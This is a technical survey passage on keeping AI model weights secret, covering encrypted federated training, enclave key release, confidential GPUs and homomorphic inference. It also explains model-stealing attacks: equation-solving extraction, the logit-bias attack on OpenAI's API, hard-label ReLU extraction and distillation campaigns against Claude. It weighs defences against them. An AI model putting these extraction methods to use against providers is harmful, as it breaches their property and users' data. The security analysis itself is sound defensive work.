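*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes keeping the model encrypted even while clients train it. Each client receives the encrypted weights, trains on its own data without decrypting them, and returns an encrypted result. If somebody needs to inspect the model, the server makes a separate copy and adds Gaussian noise to it while it is still encrypted. The server must not see the decrypted copy, because it generated the noise and could subtract it. This design hides the weights from both the clients and the server, but clients must train on ciphertexts, which takes far more computation than ordinary training.

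### What the encryption costs

With a 2,048-bit $n$, a Paillier ciphertext takes 512 bytes. If a client encrypted each weight separately, an update to McMahan and colleagues' largest language model would grow from 19.8 megabytes to 2.5 gigabytes. Clients can avoid most of this growth by packing many weights into one plaintext. If each weight gets 26 bits, as in Bonawitz and colleagues' calculation for 1,024 clients, 78 weights fit into one ciphertext and the update takes about 32 megabytes.

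Clients can also shrink their uploads by moving work to the server. In the framework that Correia, Silva and colleagues describe in *Federated Learning* (2025), clients encrypt their updates with PASTA, a fast cipher whose ciphertexts are small. They also send the PASTA key, encrypted homomorphically. The server then runs PASTA's decryption under homomorphic encryption, which produces homomorphic ciphertexts that it can add but not read. Cryptographers call this "hybrid" encryption, a third use of the word. This method increased the server's computation for each client by a factor of roughly 15,621.

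Clients can also encrypt only the most revealing part of an update. They estimate which entries would help gradient inversion most, agree on a list, encrypt those entries and send the rest unencrypted. Encrypting a tenth of the entries with unpacked Paillier would make the update about 14 times its original size, compared with 128 times for encrypting them all.

This saves a lot, but it hides the model poorly because the server still receives nine tenths of the weights. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, hiding only the largest weights did little to hinder a thief. Users' data may not be safe either, since Feng and colleagues' attack needed only 1% of a gradient's entries.

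### Letting the clients remove the masks

EIFL, Liao and colleagues' system for jointly owned models, uses the masks of ordinary secure aggregation instead of homomorphic encryption, but the clients, rather than the server, remove the masks.

In the earlier example, three clients held 5, 7 and 9 and sent 77, 11 and 32 after adding both kinds of mask. The pairwise masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets 120, or 20 modulo 100. In the ordinary protocol, the clients would now give the server the information it needs to remove the self-masks of 11, 58 and 30. In EIFL, they encrypt that information for one another, and the server only delivers it. Each client subtracts the self-masks' total of 99 from 20 and gets 21 modulo 100, while the server has only the masked total of 20.

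The clients also check the server's addition. Suppose their updates have two entries each:

| | Update | Inner product with $V = (2, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | (5, 1) | 13 |
| Client 2 | (7, 2) | 20 |
| Client 3 | (9, 3) | 27 |
| Sum | (21, 6) | 60 |

Each client computes the inner product of its update with a random vector $V$ and shares the result under a mask. The total, 60, must equal the inner product of $V$ with the new model, which is $2 \times 21 + 3 \times 6 = 60$. If the server changed the model to (22, 6), the inner product would be 62.

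If the server knew $V$ in advance, it could send (24, 4), which also gives 60. The clients therefore derive $V$ from a hash of the masked sum they receive, so any change to the sum also changes $V$. This means EIFL's vector doesn't have to be secret, unlike in earlier schemes, where the clients agreed on a secret vector beforehand and a server that learned it could cheat.

The check compares only one number, so it gives less protection than Liao and colleagues claim. They argue that forging a result would take a search that grows exponentially with the number of weights. But the server knows the true masked sum, so it can alter that sum, calculate the new $V$ and see privately whether it would pass. If the arithmetic is modulo $2^{32}$, about one alteration in four billion passes by chance, and a computer can try that many. Using much larger numbers in the check would fix this.

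The privacy proof also assumes that no client helps the server. This assumption is hard to avoid when every client holds the finished model, but it requires the group to control its own membership, because a server that could enrol a client of its own would receive the weights.

With 100 clients and 100,000 weights, EIFL's encryption of the model adds about 4 milliseconds per client, compared with 31 seconds in VCD-FL, an earlier scheme with the same aim. That figure excludes removing the masks, which takes each client another 4.3 seconds. In ordinary secure aggregation, the server does this work. All the steps together take a client about 9 seconds. At that rate, a model with 5 million weights would need about seven minutes per round on the researchers' desktop processor, which may suit banks that train overnight but not phones.

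EIFL had little effect on accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, a model trained with it reached 78.2% accuracy after 168 rounds, compared with 79.0% after 152 rounds for ordinary federated averaging. The researchers attribute most of the difference to rounding the weights to 16 bits.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

A developer that rents machines to run a model can't use these methods, because running a model involves much more than addition. It can keep the weights encrypted until they reach an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how the enclave gets the key:

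1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them with the cloud company. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The cloud company starts the enclave, which copies in the encrypted weights and connects to the key service.
3. The enclave sends an attestation report that covers its software and a temporary public key.
4. The key service checks the report against a list of approved programs. If it matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
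5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering queries.

The cloud company can read the enclave's program, so the program must not contain any secrets. It should be a general loader that can run many models. The developer also has to make sure the loader does nothing with the weights except run them.

The most convenient place for the key service is the developer's account with the cloud company that hosts the model, but an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights without any enclave. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids that risk, but the developer then has to secure the service and check attestation reports correctly. The developer can also put the service inside the enclave so that the key never leaves protected memory, but this is difficult on some systems because the enclave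 has nowhere permanent to store the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on securing model weights, which recommends that last arrangement for models that capable governments might try to steal. For those models, RAND also requires protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD do not promise for their enclaves. A forged attestation report does more lasting damage here than it does to users' updates, because a stolen update exposes one client, while a thief who fools the key service once has the whole model permanently.

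### Confidential graphics processors

Large models run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover the GPU as well as the main processor. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode in which the chip produces its own attestation report, turns off debugging features and encrypts the data it exchanges with the enclave and other GPUs.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, measured how much the protection slows a machine by running the same work with it on and off. They did not test whether the protection works. It slowed query answering by 1% to 3% on well-configured systems and by 30% to 40% on systems with standard settings. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

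The large slowdowns came from the many small commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Each took about 16 microseconds with the protection on and 3.5 without it. In a test that imitated one step of a language model, sending 181 commands separately made the step 2.4 times as long, but bundling them into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. The protection barely slowed the calculations on the GPU.

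Overheads are low partly because of a choice about which attacks to defend against. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that chip makers have given up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for fast enclaves. It describes the resulting products as collaborations between chip makers and cloud companies.

### What AI developers have built

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design for the company's own models that works even with accelerators that lack a confidential mode. Most of the inference software runs outside the protected area. A small trusted loader on a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed and the company's build system has then signed. Anthropic, which calls this early work, still relies on its cloud providers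 for physical security and for the hypervisor, so this version defends the weights against intruders much better than against the provider.

Anthropic also suggests limiting how much data can leave a server that holds readable weights. Answers are much smaller than models, so the limit can slow a thief without bothering users. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days.

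The Canadian developer Cohere added enclaves to Model Vault, its service for business customers, in September 2026. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the service combines Intel or AMD enclaves with confidential Nvidia GPUs. This hardware could also shield Cohere's weights from the cloud company, but Cohere's stated goal in its *Security Model* is to prevent everyone, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and the model's answers.

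Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal on October 21 for developers who want to protect their weights and control the software themselves when running frontier models on other companies' dedicated servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Cohere plans to use it in Model Vault.

#### Weights on the customer's own machines

Some customers want the model on hardware they control, perhaps for legal reasons. Nvidia's reference design for this case uses the same kind of key release. The customer's staff can start the machine or switch it off but should not be able to read the weights. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design does not cover physical attacks, side channels, flaws in the inference program or a dishonest administrator of the key service. The exclusion of physical attacks matters more here than in a cloud because the customer, who might want to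 copy the model, has physical access to the machine.

In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for specifying when a key service may release a model's key. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that the protected program first requests a single-use challenge. Its attestation reports must include that challenge, so nobody can replay an old report. The key service then checks the signatures, the program's measurement, and whether the chip maker has revoked any certificates.

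The public demonstration runs the key service and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any of this on real hardware. The standard's 91 tests similarly check the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on Intel and AMD servers.

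The standard also lets a developer withdraw access later. The key service can refuse a machine's next request for the key, but a machine that already holds the weights will delete them only if its software carries out the deletion command. Pogorelec points out that the standard does not solve the problem of stolen attestation keys.

### Running a model that stays encrypted

Fully homomorphic encryption supports multiplication as well as addition, so in principle a server could run a whole model without decrypting anything. The server would not need an enclave, and a physical attack on it would expose only ciphertext.

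Most systems use CKKS, a lattice scheme for approximate numbers. It packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, so the server can compute on all of them at once. Each multiplication uses up part of the ciphertext's capacity for further computation, which the server eventually has to restore with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. CKKS also cannot directly compute functions such as exponentials and division, so researchers approximate them with polynomials.

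In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion weights this way (*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*). Processing a 128-token prompt took 366 seconds on one H100 GPU. Two months later, You, Yang and colleagues reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight (*TurboFHE*).

An unencrypted model of this size occupies about 16 gigabytes, which an H100 can read from its memory in 5 milliseconds. Encryption therefore makes the work roughly 10,000 times slower. The times from You and colleagues cover only reading the prompt, and the model has to run again for every token of the answer.

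These systems hide the user's prompt, but the server still holds the weights in readable form. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. Hiding the weights too would mean encrypting them, which would slow the computation because every multiplication by a weight would involve two ciphertexts instead of one. It would also take much more storage. At the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, a full-size ciphertext takes about 29 megabytes and holds 32,768 numbers, so the model's 16 gigabytes of weights would become about 7 terabytes.

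Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not mature enough for AI inference, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) called enclaves the only practical protection for language models. The newer systems are much faster but don't change that conclusion for large models. At You and colleagues' processing time per weight, a model with 400 billion weights would need about 80 minutes of H100 time to read a 128-token prompt, even with its weights unencrypted.

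## Copying a model through its answers

A model calculates every answer from its weights, so each answer is an equation with the weights as unknowns. An attacker who can't read the weights but collects enough answers can sometimes solve for the weights. This method works well on small models, and researchers have used it to recover the final layer of some commercial language models. Companies that want to copy a whole language model usually train their own model to imitate its answers.

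### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a simple model that takes $d$ inputs and returns a probability $p$, for example that a payment is fraudulent. It has one weight per input and a bias $\beta$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The second equation is linear in the $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ exact answers are enough to find them. Suppose a model has two inputs, secret weights of $2$ and $-1$, and a bias of $0.5$:

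| Query $x$ | Answer $p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The first query gives the bias, 0.5. Subtracting it from the other two results gives the weights, 2 and −1. The attacker has to choose queries that give independent equations. Querying (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), for instance, would not reveal the second weight.

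Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied logistic models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices at the time, that cost less than ten cents, no matter how much data the owner had trained on. They also copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's services.

A neural network's equations are not linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers. The researchers used 11,125 queries to copy a network with 2,225 weights, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test examples.

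If the model returns only a label, such as "fraud" or "not fraud", the attacker can look for inputs at which the label changes. At those points $w \cdot x + \beta = 0$, which is again an equation in the weights. The attacker can't learn the overall scale of the weights, because doubling the weights and the bias leaves every label the same. For logistic models, this method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the model returned probabilities. For small neural networks, 108,200 queries on average produced copies that matched 99.2% of the labels on test examples.

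### The final layer of a language model

A language model turns a text into a hidden vector $g$ with $h$ entries, then multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z = W g$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per token and $h$ columns, where $h$ is the hidden dimension. Vocabularies are much larger than $h$, so the shape of $W$ limits which scores the model can produce.

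Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden dimension of 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 5) give the scores (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 4) and (2, 5, 7). In each answer, the third score is the sum of the first two, so all the answers lie in a plane. An attacker who stacks many answers into a matrix finds that its rank, the number of linearly independent answers, never exceeds 2, which reveals the hidden dimension.

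The attacker can also take the first two answers as the columns of a matrix. This matrix equals $WG$, where the columns of $G$ are the unknown hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The scores cannot reveal $G$, because for any invertible $G$,

$$(WG)(G^{-1}g) = Wg$$

The attacker therefore recovers $W$ only up to a linear transformation.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Rounding errors in real answers make the rank look larger than it is, so they looked for a sharp drop between the large components of the stacked answers and the tiny ones that rounding creates.

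The commercial interfaces (APIs) also didn't return every score. OpenAI's gave the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five alongside the usual favourite, $R$. If $y_i$ is the log probability of token $i$ in the answer, then

$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - B) - y_R$$

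Each query thus gave four scores relative to $R$, and repeating it with other tokens filled in the rest.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the dimensions. The researchers did not extract the final layers of the two GPT-3.5 models, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish those models' dimensions.

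The final layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's openly available LLaMA 7B, it holds 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the steps between layers are not linear.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing log probabilities from the API's responses would not be enough to stop it. An attacker can raise one token's bias until that token becomes the model's answer, and the bias required reveals the token's score. The best attack of this kind took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when log probabilities were available.

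A normalisation step near the end of the model also constrains the unknown matrix $G$. It puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, so the scores lie on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Fitting that ellipsoid narrows $G$ to a rotation or reflection, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) analyses when an attacker can do this.

### Recovering deeper layers from labels

Researchers have gone further with small image classifiers that use ReLU neurons. Suppose a network answers "dog" when

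$$x_2 - \max(0,\, x_1 - 1) > 0$$

and "cat" otherwise. The boundary between the labels is flat while $x_1$ is below 1, then slopes upwards. It bends where the neuron switches on. An attacker can trace the boundary by querying points on either side of it, and every bend gives an equation for some neuron's weights. Enough bends reveal the weights up to their scale and sign. A separate step then works out the sign, which determines on which side of the bend the neuron is on.

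Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, reported extracting all 935,370 weights and biases of a photo classifier from the labels it output. The best earlier method would have taken about $2^{256}$ steps. However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the software that recovered the signs in this test had access to the network's internals, which a real attacker would not have.

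Neurons that are almost always on are also hard to find, because they rarely produce a bend. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that finding one becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks, and that ignoring even one can spoil the copy. It proposes recovering these neurons' weights from their effects on later layers.

Ito and colleagues combined this idea with a new way to find the signs that needs no extra queries. In September 2026 they reported the first complete extraction of trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. The networks had only 64 or 96 hidden neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs. The attacker must know the network's architecture and be able to enter any numbers as inputs. These methods can't handle language models, which accept only tokens and contain attention layers.

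### Training an imitation

In distillation, the attacker sends many queries and trains a "student" model to give similar answers, without solving equations for the original's weights. This works on models of any size, and the student can capture much of what makes the original valuable. But the student has its own weights and may have a different architecture, so it reveals almost nothing about the original's weights. It would not help someone decode a client's update, because gradient inversion usually needs the weights the client used.

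Distillation is also an ordinary way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. The 2026 dispute was about companies distilling competitors' models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google disclosed similar activity that month.

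Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, alleged much larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

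Most of these campaigns sought Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before answering, because those steps are especially useful as training data. Claude returns only a reference to its full reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

These campaigns also exposed users' data. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi passed their own customers' conversations to Claude, probably without the customers' knowledge. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses or working passwords.

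#### How strong is the evidence?

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' AI development. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusations in a longer debate about where standard industry practice becomes fraud.

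Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic used its February findings to argue for export controls, which it already supported. The advisory contains at least one error. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

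The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the student models improved. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

### What the defences cost

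Owners can make copying harder, but most defences also affect honest users. Many also depend on a server between the user and the model. There is no such server when the model runs offline on the attacker's device, even if an enclave keeps the attacker from reading the weights out of memory.

| Defence | Cost to ordinary users | On the attacker's own device |
|---|---|---|
| Return fewer scores | They can't tell a confident answer from a guess | Works if the enclave hides the scores |
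| Round the scores or add noise | Less precise scores | Works if the enclave does it |
| Limit queries | Interruptions for heavy users | Needs a counter that the attacker can't reset |
| Detect and ban copiers | Monitoring, identity checks and mistaken bans | The owner sees no queries and has no account to ban |
| Give suspected copiers altered answers | Worse answers for anyone wrongly suspected | The owner can't compare activity across users |
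| Watermark the answers | Slightly less natural wording, or a few odd answers | Works, but only as evidence after the copying |

Returning fewer scores is most useful against exact recovery. Removing the bias option would have blocked the attack on OpenAI's models, but developers use it to control a model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting developers list forbidden tokens instead. None of these measures hinders distillation, which needs only the text that every user receives.

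Rounding a model's probabilities gives limited protection against copying. If the logistic model in the example rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker would still get weights of 1.95 and −0.98. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places had no effect on their attacks on larger logistic models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attacks, but they still worked far better than attacks using labels alone.

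A query limit can't stop an attack that needs only 41 queries, and a distiller can spread its queries over many accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 860 a day per account, which a busy developer with an automated coding assistant might reach. The provider could count queries across all accounts, but it would have to keep records of what everyone asked.

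Providers detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. Anthropic blocks requests it links to a campaign, bans the accounts and asks some suspicious users to prove their identity. Detection is harder to combine with hiding prompts from the provider. A company like Cohere, which wants customers' prompts to be unreadable even to itself, would have to run its detector inside the enclave. Detection also misses copiers who never contact the provider. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Martindale describes such purchases as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

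The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Their advisory says the accused companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such measures.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that helps its owner prove that another model was trained on them. The owner could plant canaries, which are random made-up texts, in the answers to a few obscure questions, or make the model use certain words slightly more often than usual, a habit that a student model might pick up. A copier can weaken either kind of watermark by filtering or rewriting the answers before training.

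On the attacker's own device, the only certain limit on queries is the speed of the hardware. Tramèr and colleagues needed 108,200 queries to copy a small neural network from its labels, which would take three hours at ten queries a second. An enclave could count queries and stop answering, but the attacker might reset the count with a rollback attack. The owner's best remaining option is to have the enclave reveal only what the app needs. A keyboard, for example, has to show its top few suggestions but not their probabilities.
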